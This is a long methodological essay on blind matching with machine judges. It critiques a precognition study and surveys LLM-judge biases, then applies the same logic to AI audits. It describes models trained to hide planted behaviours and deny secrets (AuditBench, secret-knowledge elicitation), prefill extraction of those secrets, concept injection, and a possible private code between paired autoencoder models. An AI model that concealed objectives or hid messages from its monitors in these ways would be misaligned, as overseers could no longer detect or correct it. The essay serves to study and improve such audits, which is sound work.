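The two people were the only judges in the preregistered plan. The researchers gave no p-value because the survey software forced the two judges' ratings to add up to 100, which made the ratings depend on one another. Chance alone would produce three or more hits about a third of the time. The online workers received two dollars each, and the researchers suspected these workers had looked at the pictures and skipped the text.

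The researchers report p = 0.033 for five hits. They describe the analysis as exploratory and say they did not correct for the number of attempts. Five models and four combinations of material gave 20 scores. If those scores were independent, at least one would reach five hits by luck about half the time. The scores share the same dreams and targets, so the true probability is lower, but it is still above 0.033. The reported p-value also assumes that the ten trials are independent. If a model names a different target for each dream in a set, the p-value for a single score of five rises to 0.051.

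The three models with the most hits (both OpenAI models and Nomic's) correctly matched some of the same dreams as the two human judges. Mossbridge and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had captured human sensibilities, but they compared only the correct matches, and a measure of agreement would also include the wrong ones. They also point out that for every dream, at least one of these three models found the correct match using some combination of material. With 12 attempts per dream, each with a one in five chance, a given dream would get at least one correct match by luck 93% of the time if the attempts were independent. One of these hits paired a drawing of a man on a ventilator, wearing a Keith Haring shirt, with a story about chess. The researchers suggested that the story reads like a battle and that Haring's blocky art resembles a chessboard, but someone who already knows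 the right answer can find a link like this for almost any pair.

In their results, only one of the ten dreams stood out. In it, women played backgammon in a stadium full of spectators, and the target was a story about Iranian women's rugby. The researchers used one of OpenAI's models to compare the dream with 101 pieces of text from the ten targets and the captions of 2,606 unrelated photographs. The rugby story scored 4.99 standard deviations above the average, which the researchers convert to a corrected p-value of 0.000012.

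Like Tart's p-value for the Price series, that p-value is flawed because it comes from a bell curve instead of the random draw. French drew from 478 stories, so even if the rugby story fitted the dream better than all the others, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 478. The probability of at least one such match in ten dreams would be about 0.02. The photographs are also easy decoys, since a dream about women competing in a stadium will be closer to a sports story than to captions of assorted objects and scenes.

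Kennedy cites this study in the Psi Encyclopedia as a recent example of the leak from earlier targets. Suppose Green avoided every earlier target in a set but knew nothing about the next one, and the judge could tell which targets he had avoided. The first dream would have a one in five chance of a hit, the second one in four, and so on up to the fifth, which would be a certain hit. That adds up to an average of 2.3 hits per set, or 4.6 in ten dreams, close to the five hits the best models got. Real avoidance would be much less complete, but the backgammon dream was the fifth in its set, where avoidance helps most.

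An embedding judge could easily fix both problems. The team could use it to compare each dream with every story in the collection that had not yet been a target. That leaves about 470 candidates, more than any human judge would read for each dream. Avoiding earlier targets would then give no advantage, and the rank of the right story would give a valid p-value.

The paper's abstract reports "clear evidence for precognition", but its conclusion calls the evidence "weak but encouraging" and recommends a preregistered experiment to confirm it. French and another author, Alan Pickering, do not accept that the scientific case for precognition has been made.

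### The order of the candidates

In most research on language-model judges, the judge picks the better of two answers rather than the target that fits a description. The biases found in this research do less damage in matching, as long as the experimenter draws the target and the order of the candidates at random. Suppose a judge recognises the right target in 40% of trials and otherwise picks the first of four candidates. If the right target always came first, the judge would score 100%. In random order it scores 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 55% on average, the same as if it guessed at random in the other 60% of trials. A bias of this kind can hide information in the descriptions, but it can't produce more hits on average than guessing would.

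Models differ widely in how strongly they favour an answer for its position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the two positions almost equally often, while Qwen 3 8B chose one of them about 69% of the time. Yet Qwen gave nearly the same verdicts when it received the same prompts again. Repeatability therefore doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that always chose the first answer would also be perfectly repeatable.

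A model can give different verdicts on the same prompt, so some verdicts that change when the answers are swapped would have changed anyway. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore took the share of verdicts that changed when they swapped the answers and subtracted the share that changed when they sent an identical prompt again. The difference was 37 and 21 percentage points for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for five judges from 2026. All seven had instructions to ignore the order.

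The improvement may not extend to pictures. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tests models as judges of edited images. Swapping the order reversed 60.9% of one model's verdicts, while repeating the same question reversed 10.5%.

*SCENEANYTHING* (Xue, Hadadan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds editable 3D scenes from video. Its judges see an original frame and two reconstructions and decide which reconstruction is closer, or call a tie. Three judges given pairs of identical images chose a side in 61 of 66 verdicts. The system therefore shows every pair in both orders and counts a win only if the same reconstruction wins twice. It also mixes identical pairs into each batch. If a judge picks a side on one of these in both orders, the system runs the full set of comparisons instead of stopping early.

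Xue and colleagues found another bias when they compared vegetation from two versions of a scene. All 18 verdicts favored the version with the richer background, but the verdicts reversed when the team placed both sets of plants in the same scene. The candidate pictures in a matching test should therefore be similar in detail and finish, or the judge may keep choosing the most elaborate one.

Counting only consistent verdicts also leaves an easier set of trials. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the answer key on 60% to 69% of the pairs where they gave the same verdict after the order was swapped, but on only 47% to 51% of the others. An evaluator who drops inconsistent trials from a matching test should report how many were dropped and give the hit rate with and without them.

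### Length and tone

Early language-model judges tended to prefer longer answers, but newer ones don't all share this preference. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), several models favoured answers the researchers had padded, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter versions and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Lukassen and colleagues found that padding a better answer made all five of the 2026 language models they tested judge against it.

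Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. This doesn't contradict the other results, because a correlation across many different answers can be close to zero even if padding one of them would change the verdict. Deliberately padding answers is therefore a better test of whether length affects the verdict.

Tone had a larger effect. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight *typed decision models*, which give a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, such as cheerful or angry, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Ordinary language-model judges from 2026 showed a similar weakness. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

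When a judge compares one description with several candidate targets, the description's tone can't favour any of them because it is the same for all. But if three candidates are dry two-line summaries and the fourth is an enthusiastic paragraph, the judge may choose or avoid the fourth for reasons unrelated to the description. The evaluator should write all the candidates in the same style and to the same length.

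### Own outputs and related models

Several studies had reported that language models prefer their own answers. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to tell which is right. To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge prefers that answer just as often, it isn't favouring itself. On average, this baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Certain models still showed some self-preference after correcting for it. On one set of open-ended questions, Gemma 2 9B preferred its own worse answers 43.5% of the time, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained.

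Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher ratings on average. This preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings as one of two neighbouring scores. Labels still affected the ratings, whether or not they were true. Selections of similar quality averaged about 4.9 when labelled in the prompt as the judge's own and 4.5 when labelled as another language model's.

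Judges also favor prose by related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used four older model families and never let a judge score its own outputs. Each family's answers received 3 to 8 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Blind human ratings of quality did not explain the difference. Familiarity may be part of the reason, because each word of a related model's text was about twice as predictable to the judge. Controlling for this predictability reduced the effect by 61%.

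In a matching test, a judge model related to the describer may share its associations as well as its style. A model trained to favour a certain supplier might describe its habit as "steady, northern, a little old-fashioned". A judge with similar training may connect those words with the right supplier, while people and unrelated models can't. The hits would reflect real information about the habit in the description, but a human reader couldn't use it. May's knowledge of his viewers' private vocabulary raised the same problem.

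Shared associations can also create false hits if a model chooses the targets. Chae and colleagues found that a simple classifier could correctly identify which of the ten models had made a selection in 51% of cases, compared with 10% by chance, even though the models had written no text. A model asked to pick a supplier at random will probably also pick some more often than others, and a related model acting as judge may guess which. The evaluator should therefore draw the targets with a random number generator.

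### Agreement with people

Raw agreement with people can be misleading, because two judges will sometimes agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On a well-known collection of chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues found that the best judges agreed with people about 85% of the time but had a kappa of only about 0.5. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason for the gap, can't fully explain it, because 85% agreement with two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. The lower value probably also reflects ties, since the 85% leaves out the pairs that people had called equal.

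The ranking of the judges also changed from test to test. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on those chatbot answers and twentieth of 21 on questions with objectively correct answers. An evaluator can't assume that a judge that did well on other tests will be good at matching.

*VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 vision models as judges on 309 comparisons from computer vision papers. In each comparison, the paper's authors had said which method's output was best on a named criterion, such as sharpness. The judges saw the criterion and two to four unlabelled outputs. The best judge picked the authors' winner 69% of the time, compared with 32% expected by chance.

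Since authors usually name their own method as the winner, the team asked two people to answer 126 of the questions without seeing the authors' claims. On the 88 questions where both made a choice, one agreed with the authors 62.5% of the time and the other 68.2%, and they agreed with each other 70.5% of the time. The best automated judge agreed with the authors about as often as these two people did.

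The team then changed the input for six of the judges:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Blank images | 27–31% correct, close to chance |
| Images from another question | 27–33% correct, close to chance |
| "Which output is better overall?" instead of the named criterion | Judges kept 86–97% of their accuracy |
| Options in every cyclic order | Same choice every time on 20–65% of questions |

The first two rows show that the judges used the images. The third shows that they mostly picked the output that looked best overall, whatever the question asked. Without this control, an evaluator might have taken 69% as evidence that the judges could assess sharpness, shape and so on separately. Similarly, a matching judge told to compare only shapes may still go by overall impression. The evaluator can check this by removing the instruction and seeing whether the verdicts change.

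### What a machine repairs

A language model that judges each trial in a new conversation doesn't get tired and has no access to earlier transcripts. Its ranking at one place can't influence its ranking at the next, as could have happened with SRI's single judge. It also can't pick up traces of one trial's target in another trial's description, as Wiseman and Milton feared in the SAIC experiment. Language models are also cheap. Mossbridge and colleagues paid about 200 dollars in total for ten online workers per dream. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, 1,000 verdicts from a 2026 language model cost between 0.31 and 7.28 dollars.

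Language models repeat their own verdicts more consistently than people do, but not perfectly. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two models each judged the same 80 pairs of answers ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5% of the pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on roughly 80%.

Low cost makes it tempting to use a large panel of judges, but their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

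k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent judges. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%.

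People share errors too, but less than models do. By the same measure, Kohli estimates that the human annotators were worth 5.8 independent judges on these questions. Choosing a more varied panel of models helps only a little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and neither model family nor prompt style explained their shared errors.

When models agree with each other but not with the key, they may still be right. On ten of the questions in Vu and colleagues' study, none of the 21 judges chose the authors' winner, and typically 17 of them chose the same other image. The two human raters had answered six of these ten questions, and at least one of them agreed with the models on four.

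### Checking a machine judge

For the test with 100 trained models and four candidate suppliers each, the evaluator can show the judge every reply four times, moving the first candidate to the end of the list each time, so that each supplier appears once in every position. This takes 400 calls and would cost about three dollars at most at the prices above. As with repeated calls in one order, averaging the judge's ratings or probabilities is better than taking a vote. In Vu and colleagues' tests, averaging probabilities raised a small model's accuracy on one set of questions from 47.0% to 56.7%. In a separate test, a vote that counted ties as wrong did worse than a single reading for five of six judges.

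Some trials should contain two copies of the same supplier's description under different letters. A judge that rates the copies very differently is responding to position. In other trials, the evaluator can replace the reply with one from a model whose list of suppliers was completely different. The judge should then do no better than chance at picking the supplier that the original model favoured. If it is as confident on these trials as on the real ones, its confidence does not indicate whether a match is right.

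People should also match a random sample of the replies without seeing the machine's matches, so that the evaluator can compare the two sets trial by trial. If the machine correctly matches replies that people get wrong, someone should read those replies closely, because its success may come from a subtle clue, a leak or an association that only related models share. A second machine judge from a different developer helps narrow down the cause. If only the judge related to the tested model succeeds, shared associations are the most likely explanation.

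The evaluator should specify in advance the embedding model or judge, the prompt and the method of combining verdicts, as well as the score and the number of trials.

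## Model evaluations in which a hidden target exists

The models trained to favour a supplier are an invented example, but researchers have run many evaluations with the same structure. They plant a fact in a model, or pick one they already know, obtain a free-form description of it, and have a judge decide whether the description fits. None of the evaluations below applies the SRI procedure by name, and most lack part of it, most often the decoys. Without decoys, the judge compares the description only with the right answer, much as happened when the SRI team took a describer to the site after a trial.

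### Audits of models with a planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have and conceal an unwanted behaviour, and another group tries to identify it. Samuel Marks and colleagues organised such a game in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams detected the hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model during training. The teams were blind, but all four investigated the same model, so there was only one target. They also can't repeat the game with that model, because they now know the answer.

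AuditBench provides more targets and replaces the human teams with a language model that can repeat the task. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour has four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to disclose it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model at length and then submits up to ten predictions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the predictions together with the true behaviour and decides whether any of them captures it.

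When a model is audited for a planted behaviour, that behaviour is the hidden target, and the investigator's list of predictions serves as the transcript. The describer is therefore the investigator rather than the model, which rarely discloses the behaviour. There are no decoys, so nobody can calculate how often the predictions would match the target by chance.

Investigators who could only chat with the models succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which has the model continue the openings of many different documents, raised this to 58.0%. The continuations can bring out things the model would deny in conversation. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from made-up documents describing it. On the hardest type of model, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

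The comparison between tools doesn't need a chance level, because every investigator could make ten predictions and faced the same judge. The 35.5% is harder to interpret, because an investigator who had never contacted the model could list ten common chatbot faults, such as flattery and invented citations, and would sometimes be right. Luck can't explain all the successes. With one model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation, the chat-only investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, so ten guesses seldom include that behaviour by accident. With the document tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16. But luck may contribute more to the score for flattery. A mismatched baseline, in which the judge checks each list of predictions against the 13 behaviours that the model doesn't have, would measure this without new audits.

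### A vague answer before two kinds of judge

Suppose the behaviour planted in a model is flattery, and an investigator submits a single prediction, that the model tries hard to please the people it talks to. A judge who sees the planted behaviour may well say that the prediction fits.

The prediction also fits four other behaviours on AuditBench's list: agreeing with users when they are wrong, encouraging users' attachment to the model, giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. A blind judge choosing among all 14 behaviours has no reason to prefer flattery to these four, and will be right one time in five.

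The difference is larger over a whole series. The table shows what three investigators would score if each audited one model per behaviour.

| What the investigator submits | Lenient judge who sees the true behaviour | Blind judge who chooses among 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The same vague sentence every time | 36% | 7% |
| Ten of the 14 behaviours, picked at random | 71% | 7% |
| The right behaviour, named exactly | 100% | 100% |

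With the blind judge, the first two investigators score no better than chance, which is 1 in 14, or 7%. The lenient judge gives the first investigator 36%, almost exactly the real score of the chat-only investigators. The match is a coincidence, because AuditBench instructs its judge to reject vague or general observations. Such strict instructions rule out the vague sentence but not the ten guesses, because each guess may be specific.

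Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a formula for how much a statement rules out. If μ is the share of possible targets of which the statement is true, then

Informativeness = −log μ

Using base-2 logarithms, the vague sentence scores −log₂(5/14), or 1.5 bits, and the exact name of the behaviour scores 3.8 bits. A statement that is true of every model scores zero, but a judge who checks only whether it is true will always accept it. Denamganaï writes that a describer can win such a game by "saying nothing".

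Knowing the answer also makes evidence look clearer than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues tested their tools outside a full audit by showing a judge the true behaviour and a tool's output, and asking whether the output would help an auditor who didn't know the behaviour. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the investigator in a full audit. In one case, summaries of test conversations described a model's escalating enthusiasm directly, but investigators misread it as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

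The researchers conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of it. Similarly, anyone who has seen the swimming pool can find it in Price's description. Hindsight is only part of the explanation, since investigators never used the plain version of the document tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A blind choice among 14 behaviours would be a useful intermediate test, because the judge would have to recognise the right hypothesis but not think of it.

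### Secret words, instructions and facts about the user

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. An auditor, a smaller language model, reads one exchange with the trained model and guesses the secret. In some conditions it also receives information from inside the model, such as the words its middle layers seem to encode. The auditor is told what kind of secret to look for but not the answer, so it is a blind judge. The paper uses three kinds of secret, which differ in how many answers are possible.

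| Secret | Auditor's task | Score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word (gold, moon or flag) | One guess, any word | Right or wrong | Not fixed |
| An instruction in a simple code | Five guesses in its own words | Best similarity to the true instruction, rated by GPT-4 | Not fixed |
| The user's gender | One guess, male or female | Right or wrong | 50% |

Only the gender test includes a decoy. It has every part of blind matching, but its secret has just two values. A permutation test that swaps two targets therefore can't give a p-value below 0.5, however many of the 1,000 responses the auditor judges correctly.

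Better evidence comes from a control in which the team extracted the same kind of internal information from the original model, before it had learned any secret. This information didn't help the auditor and sometimes misled it, so the useful signal came from training the model on the secret. The one exception was the coded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The control works like a mismatched baseline, but it replaces the describer with one that has no secret instead of replacing the target with a wrong one.

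Taking the best of five guesses raises the score for the coded instructions. If an uninformed guess had a 10% chance of being close, at least one of five would be close 41% of the time. The auditors without extra information also had five guesses, so the comparison between methods is still fair. The team's 20 test instructions could serve as decoys for one another. A judge who had to pick one of them would have a 5% chance of being right by luck.

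The most effective methods began the model's answer for it. A model given the opening words "My secret is:" often completes the sentence truthfully. With such prompts the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instructions and on gender, but seldom on the secret words. A significance test adds little when the model's answer contains the secret. Matching is more useful for indirect evidence, where a reader could be seeing a pattern that isn't there. For example, one of the internal methods sometimes produced words for both genders.

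The team also found a leak in the study. In an earlier version, the training data for the secret words and genders contained little else, which biased the models' activations towards the secret and made the internal methods look unrealistically good at finding the secret words. The team fixed this by mixing in ten times as many unrelated conversations.

### Naming an injected concept

A model's account of itself is easier to check if the experimenter controls what there is to report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with *concept injection*. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He then added the vector to the model's activations during a different task. He used both kinds of judge in two experiments.

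In the experiment where the judge had the answer, researchers told the model that they would inject a thought about a particular word on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent and claim detection before or while naming the word or something closely related. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

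Lindsey found the best setting by searching over layers and injection strengths, which tends to inflate a rate based on 50 trials. But a reworded prompt gave 18%, so the inflation was probably small.

The trials without an injection show that Opus 4.1 doesn't claim to detect thoughts indiscriminately. They can't show whether the judge was too lenient in matching the model's answers to injected words, because these trials have no injected word. When Lindsey injected "secrecy", the model suggested "concealment, hiddenness, or privacy", which is clearly close. But the judge might also accept a reply about things not being what they seem, which would fit "illusions" and "masquerades", two other words on Lindsey's list, at least as well.

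In the blind-choice experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, and asked the model what word it was thinking about. The judge then saw the model's short answer and ten words, the injected one and nine drawn at random. The judge picked the word most related to the answer, so chance was 10%. In a separate prompt, the model had to repeat the sentence exactly, to show that the injection hadn't replaced what it was reading. All the models did well above chance on the two tasks combined.

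Like the SAIC experiments, this experiment has a known target, a free-form answer, a blind judge and new decoys for every trial. The decoys are easy to rule out, since a vague answer about food is enough to separate "bread" from "volcanoes" and "satellites". The model could also name the target without introspecting, because adding a vector for "bread" makes it more likely to say "bread", whether or not it has noticed anything unusual. The other experiment addresses this problem by requiring the model to report the injection first. Lindsey therefore used the stricter judging for the easier question, though a blind judge could also have matched the targets to the names given in replies that claimed detection.

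In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported detecting an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. Of its 4,733 wrong answers, 3,542 (75%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong answer.

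Qwen's habit of answering "apple" is response bias, like the describers' tendency to describe crystals in the minerals experiment. It could not produce any hits because apple was not among the 821 concepts. If apple had been on the list, Qwen would probably have named it correctly on most of the apple trials where it claimed detection. An experimenter should therefore check which answers a model gives most often before choosing the targets.

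Lederman and Mahowald also tested whether the injection simply pushes the model towards the word, by stopping the injection before the model began its reply. The models claimed to detect something about as often as before. When the injection was in the later layers, however, they named the concept correctly much less often, which suggests that many correct names had come from the continuing push towards the word. The researchers conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying it. For this test they counted only replies that contained the actual word, because their language-model grader, which was instructed to be "extremely lenient", sometimes accepted too much.

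False alarms matter for detection as well. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, before the training that turns it into an assistant, claimed to detect an injection on about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one. Its answers therefore gave no information about whether an injection had occurred, even though its detection rate was higher than Opus 4.1's. The assistant version detected some injections and had no false alarms.

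In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, stopped the injection, then had the model pick the concept from a numbered list, which they presented in five different orders. This is a forced-choice test, like Rhine's card guessing, so it needs no free description or outside judge. The chance level is 11%. At one setting, the model assigned the right answer a probability of 99.9% when the concept was programming and 89% when it was death, but it never identified cats or bread.

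To allow for favourite answers, the team measured *mutual information*, which takes wrong choices into account:

I = Σ p(x, y) × log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

Here x is the injected concept, y is the chosen one, and the sum covers every combination. A model that always chose "truth" would be right whenever truth was the target, but its choice would not depend on the injection, so the mutual information would be zero. If a model perfectly identified nine equally common concepts, the mutual information would be log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

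The highest value was 1.66 bits, about as much information as reliably sorting the concepts into three equal groups. It is probably somewhat inflated, because it was the best of 24 combinations of instructions and background text. With a plain and accurate description of the injection, the value was 0.61 bits, and it rose to 1.05 when the prompt included a text about how introspection might work in a language model. The 1.66 bits were measured at a layer near the end of the network, and the signal was weaker in the model's final answer. An evaluator who reads only the replies may therefore underestimate how much the model has detected.

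### Describing another model's activations

The description can also come from a second model, like the verbalizers that Li and colleagues tested. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on more varied tasks. In their opening example, the model being examined plays Taboo, giving hints about the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identifies both the goal and the word from that model's activations.

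A *natural language autoencoder*, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, doesn't need questions. It consists of two adapted copies of the model under study (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short fragments of English, and the reconstructor tries to reconstruct the activation from them. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

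The activation is the hidden target, the English text is the transcript, and the reconstructor takes the place of the judge. There are no decoys. The usual score is the share of the variation between activations that the reconstructions recover. A system that ignored the text and always returned the average activation would score zero. For three Claude models, the score was about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that this score shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the text's statements are true. Similarly, in blind matching, one correct detail among twenty false ones can be enough to match a description to its target. Denamganaï tested this point on one publicly released autoencoder, using two kinds of decoy.

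When the decoys were explanations of activations from other conversations, the reconstructor preferred the right explanation in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then made harder decoys by changing one claim in each right explanation to mention something absent from the conversation. Against these, the reconstructor preferred the original only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. As with pictures reconstructed from brain scans, the perfect score against easy decoys was weak evidence that the details were right.

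The test favored the reconstructor, which had trained with the verbalizer and could compare each explanation with the actual activation, advantages that a human reader lacks. But the test also assumed that the verbalizer's original explanation was true. If it was wrong, the reconstructor could not be expected to rate it above another wrong explanation, so the verbalizer may be responsible for part of the failure.

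Two models that train together may also develop a private code, where a false phrase reliably stands for something true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in an artificial setting where the researchers knew exactly what each activation contained, and that the reconstructions depended on the false wording. Denamganaï found no sign of such a code in the released autoencoder, since another model could reword an explanation with little effect on the reconstruction. The two findings are compatible because the released system began by imitating ordinary summaries and was penalised during training for drifting away from them. Using a judge from outside the pair is still safer.

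Models with a planted secret allow a test that doesn't depend on the reconstructor. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) covers twelve Taboo models, made by training three copies of each of four base models, one to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". The verbalizers were not trained on these Taboo models, but their explanations included the secret word at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text.

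However, the verbalizer could have recovered the word from the surrounding text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) names this kind of leak as one reason describers are hard to evaluate. The questions put to the Taboo models contained none of the three words, so the verbalizer could not have recovered a word directly from a question. But if the text included the models' own hints, the verbalizer could have recovered those and inferred the word from them.

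The right comparison for the 14% to 27% is how often explanations of the "moon" model mention a ship or snow. Blind judges could also match the explanations from each base model's three versions to the three words. There are six possible matchings for one base model and 6⁴, or 1,296, for all four, so a perfect result would have a p-value of 0.0008.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a target that didn't have to be planted, the native language of an essay's writer. A model reads English essays by people with nine different native languages, and the test is whether explanations of its activations reveal the writer's language. The other eight languages serve as decoys, and guessing evenly among the nine would be right 11% of the time. But a writer's mistakes can also reveal the language, so the describer should do better than a model that sees only the essay.

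Descriptions of activations have helped some audits and not others. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave AuditBench investigators the output of activation oracles, the success rate on the model that was sceptical of AI regulation rose from 1 run in 16 to 14 in 16. But on the models trained more effectively not to confess, tools that read or changed internal states did slightly worse on average than plain chat.

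### Explaining a model's internal features

Blind choice is already common in research on *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations into many features. Each feature responds to some pattern in the text. An explainer model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short explanation, such as "names of rivers". In *detection scoring*, another model receives the explanation and a mixture of passages, and predicts which ones activate the feature.

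The hidden target is the set of activating passages, the explanation corresponds to the transcript, and the other passages are decoys. At SRI, a judge compared several transcripts with each place, whereas here the judge compares one explanation with many passages, several of which match. If half of the passages activate the feature, guessing gives 50% accuracy. A vague explanation such as "English words" also gives 50%, because the judge will accept every passage and be wrong about half of them. If the judge saw only activating passages, the same explanation would give 100%.

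*Fuzzing* tests individual words in the same way. It highlights words in a passage, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that these scores usually agree, with a correlation of about 0.73. But one explanation scored 0.9 for fuzzing and only 0.43 for detection. The judge recognised the right words when they were highlighted, but wrongly classified whole passages as not activating the feature. The hit rate therefore depends on how the evaluator presents the candidates, even with the same description and judge.

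The method has been in routine use for some time. *Group-SAE* (2024), for example, used it to check 64 randomly chosen features from each of its autoencoders. For each feature, the explainer saw ten passages that activated it and ten random ones. The same Gemini model wrote and judged the explanations, so associations that only related models share may have raised the scores.

Random passages make easy decoys. Suppose a feature responds only to football injuries and the explainer writes "football". If the other passages are about cookery and tax law, the judge will still identify the right passage every time. Adding football reports without injuries would show that the description is too broad.

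Šekrst and Geld point to a related weakness that OpenAI researchers had already acknowledged in 2023. An explanation can predict a feature's activity by describing something that merely tends to occur with the real cause, and it may then fail on different data. If a feature responds to accented letters and the test passages are all in English or French, the explanation "French text" will score well. A few Spanish passages would show that it is wrong.

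## Outputs that have no hidden target

Every evaluation in the previous section had a hidden target, such as a planted behaviour, a secret word or the passages that activate a feature. An essay, a plan or a story usually has none. Suppose a model writes a letter of advice about moving to another city. An evaluator shows it to a blind judge beside four letters by newspaper columnists, and the judge picks one as the best match. Nobody can say whether the judge was right, because the model's letter wasn't written to describe any of the four.

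Without a right answer there is also no chance level, because the chance level depends on a random draw of the target and the evaluator drew nothing. If 90% of judges picked the second letter, that figure would measure their agreement about a resemblance, not a hit rate. The evaluator could declare one letter correct, but the score would then measure similarity to one columnist, and a better letter could fail.

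The most promising substitute for a target is the *brief*, the instructions the model received. The evaluator writes several briefs, draws one at random and gives it to the model in a new conversation. The judge then sees the output and all the briefs and tries to pick the one the model received, so the test again has a right answer chosen at random.

It also changes the question, because the dispute in remote viewing was about whether any information had reached the describer. A model has read its brief, so a hit rate above chance is expected and the p-value is of little interest. It is more useful to measure how high the hit rate stays when the briefs are nearly the same.

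### Four briefs about one job offer

Suppose all four briefs come from someone with a better-paid job offer in another city who wants a page of advice. They differ in one sentence:

- Brief A: My mother lives nearby and is ill.
- Brief B: My partner can't move for two years.
- Brief C: I owe £9,000 on credit cards.
- Brief D: I have moved three times in five years.

The evaluator draws brief C. The table shows four letters a model might write and, for each, the probability that a careful judge picks the right brief.

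| Letter | Probability of a hit | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests listing pros and cons and visiting the city | 25% | Sound but general |
| Compares the raise with the higher rent and works out when the debt would be gone | 100% | Sound and useful |
| Notes that the reader has a job offer and owes £9,000, and that the choice is difficult | 100% | None |
| Says to take the job and stop repaying, because moving to another city cancels a debt | 100% | False and harmful |

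Matching separates the first letter, which fits only the general kind of request, from the other three, which fit this particular request. If the decoys had been briefs for a poem, a recipe and a tax summary, the first letter would also have scored 100%. The evaluator therefore needs near-identical briefs as decoys to test whether a model uses the details it receives.

If the model's letters had a hit rate of 55%, the formula for a judge who recognises some matches and guesses the rest gives r = 0.4, so about 40% of the letters would contain a detail that led the judge to the right brief. The score doesn't show whether those letters resemble the second, the third or the fourth.

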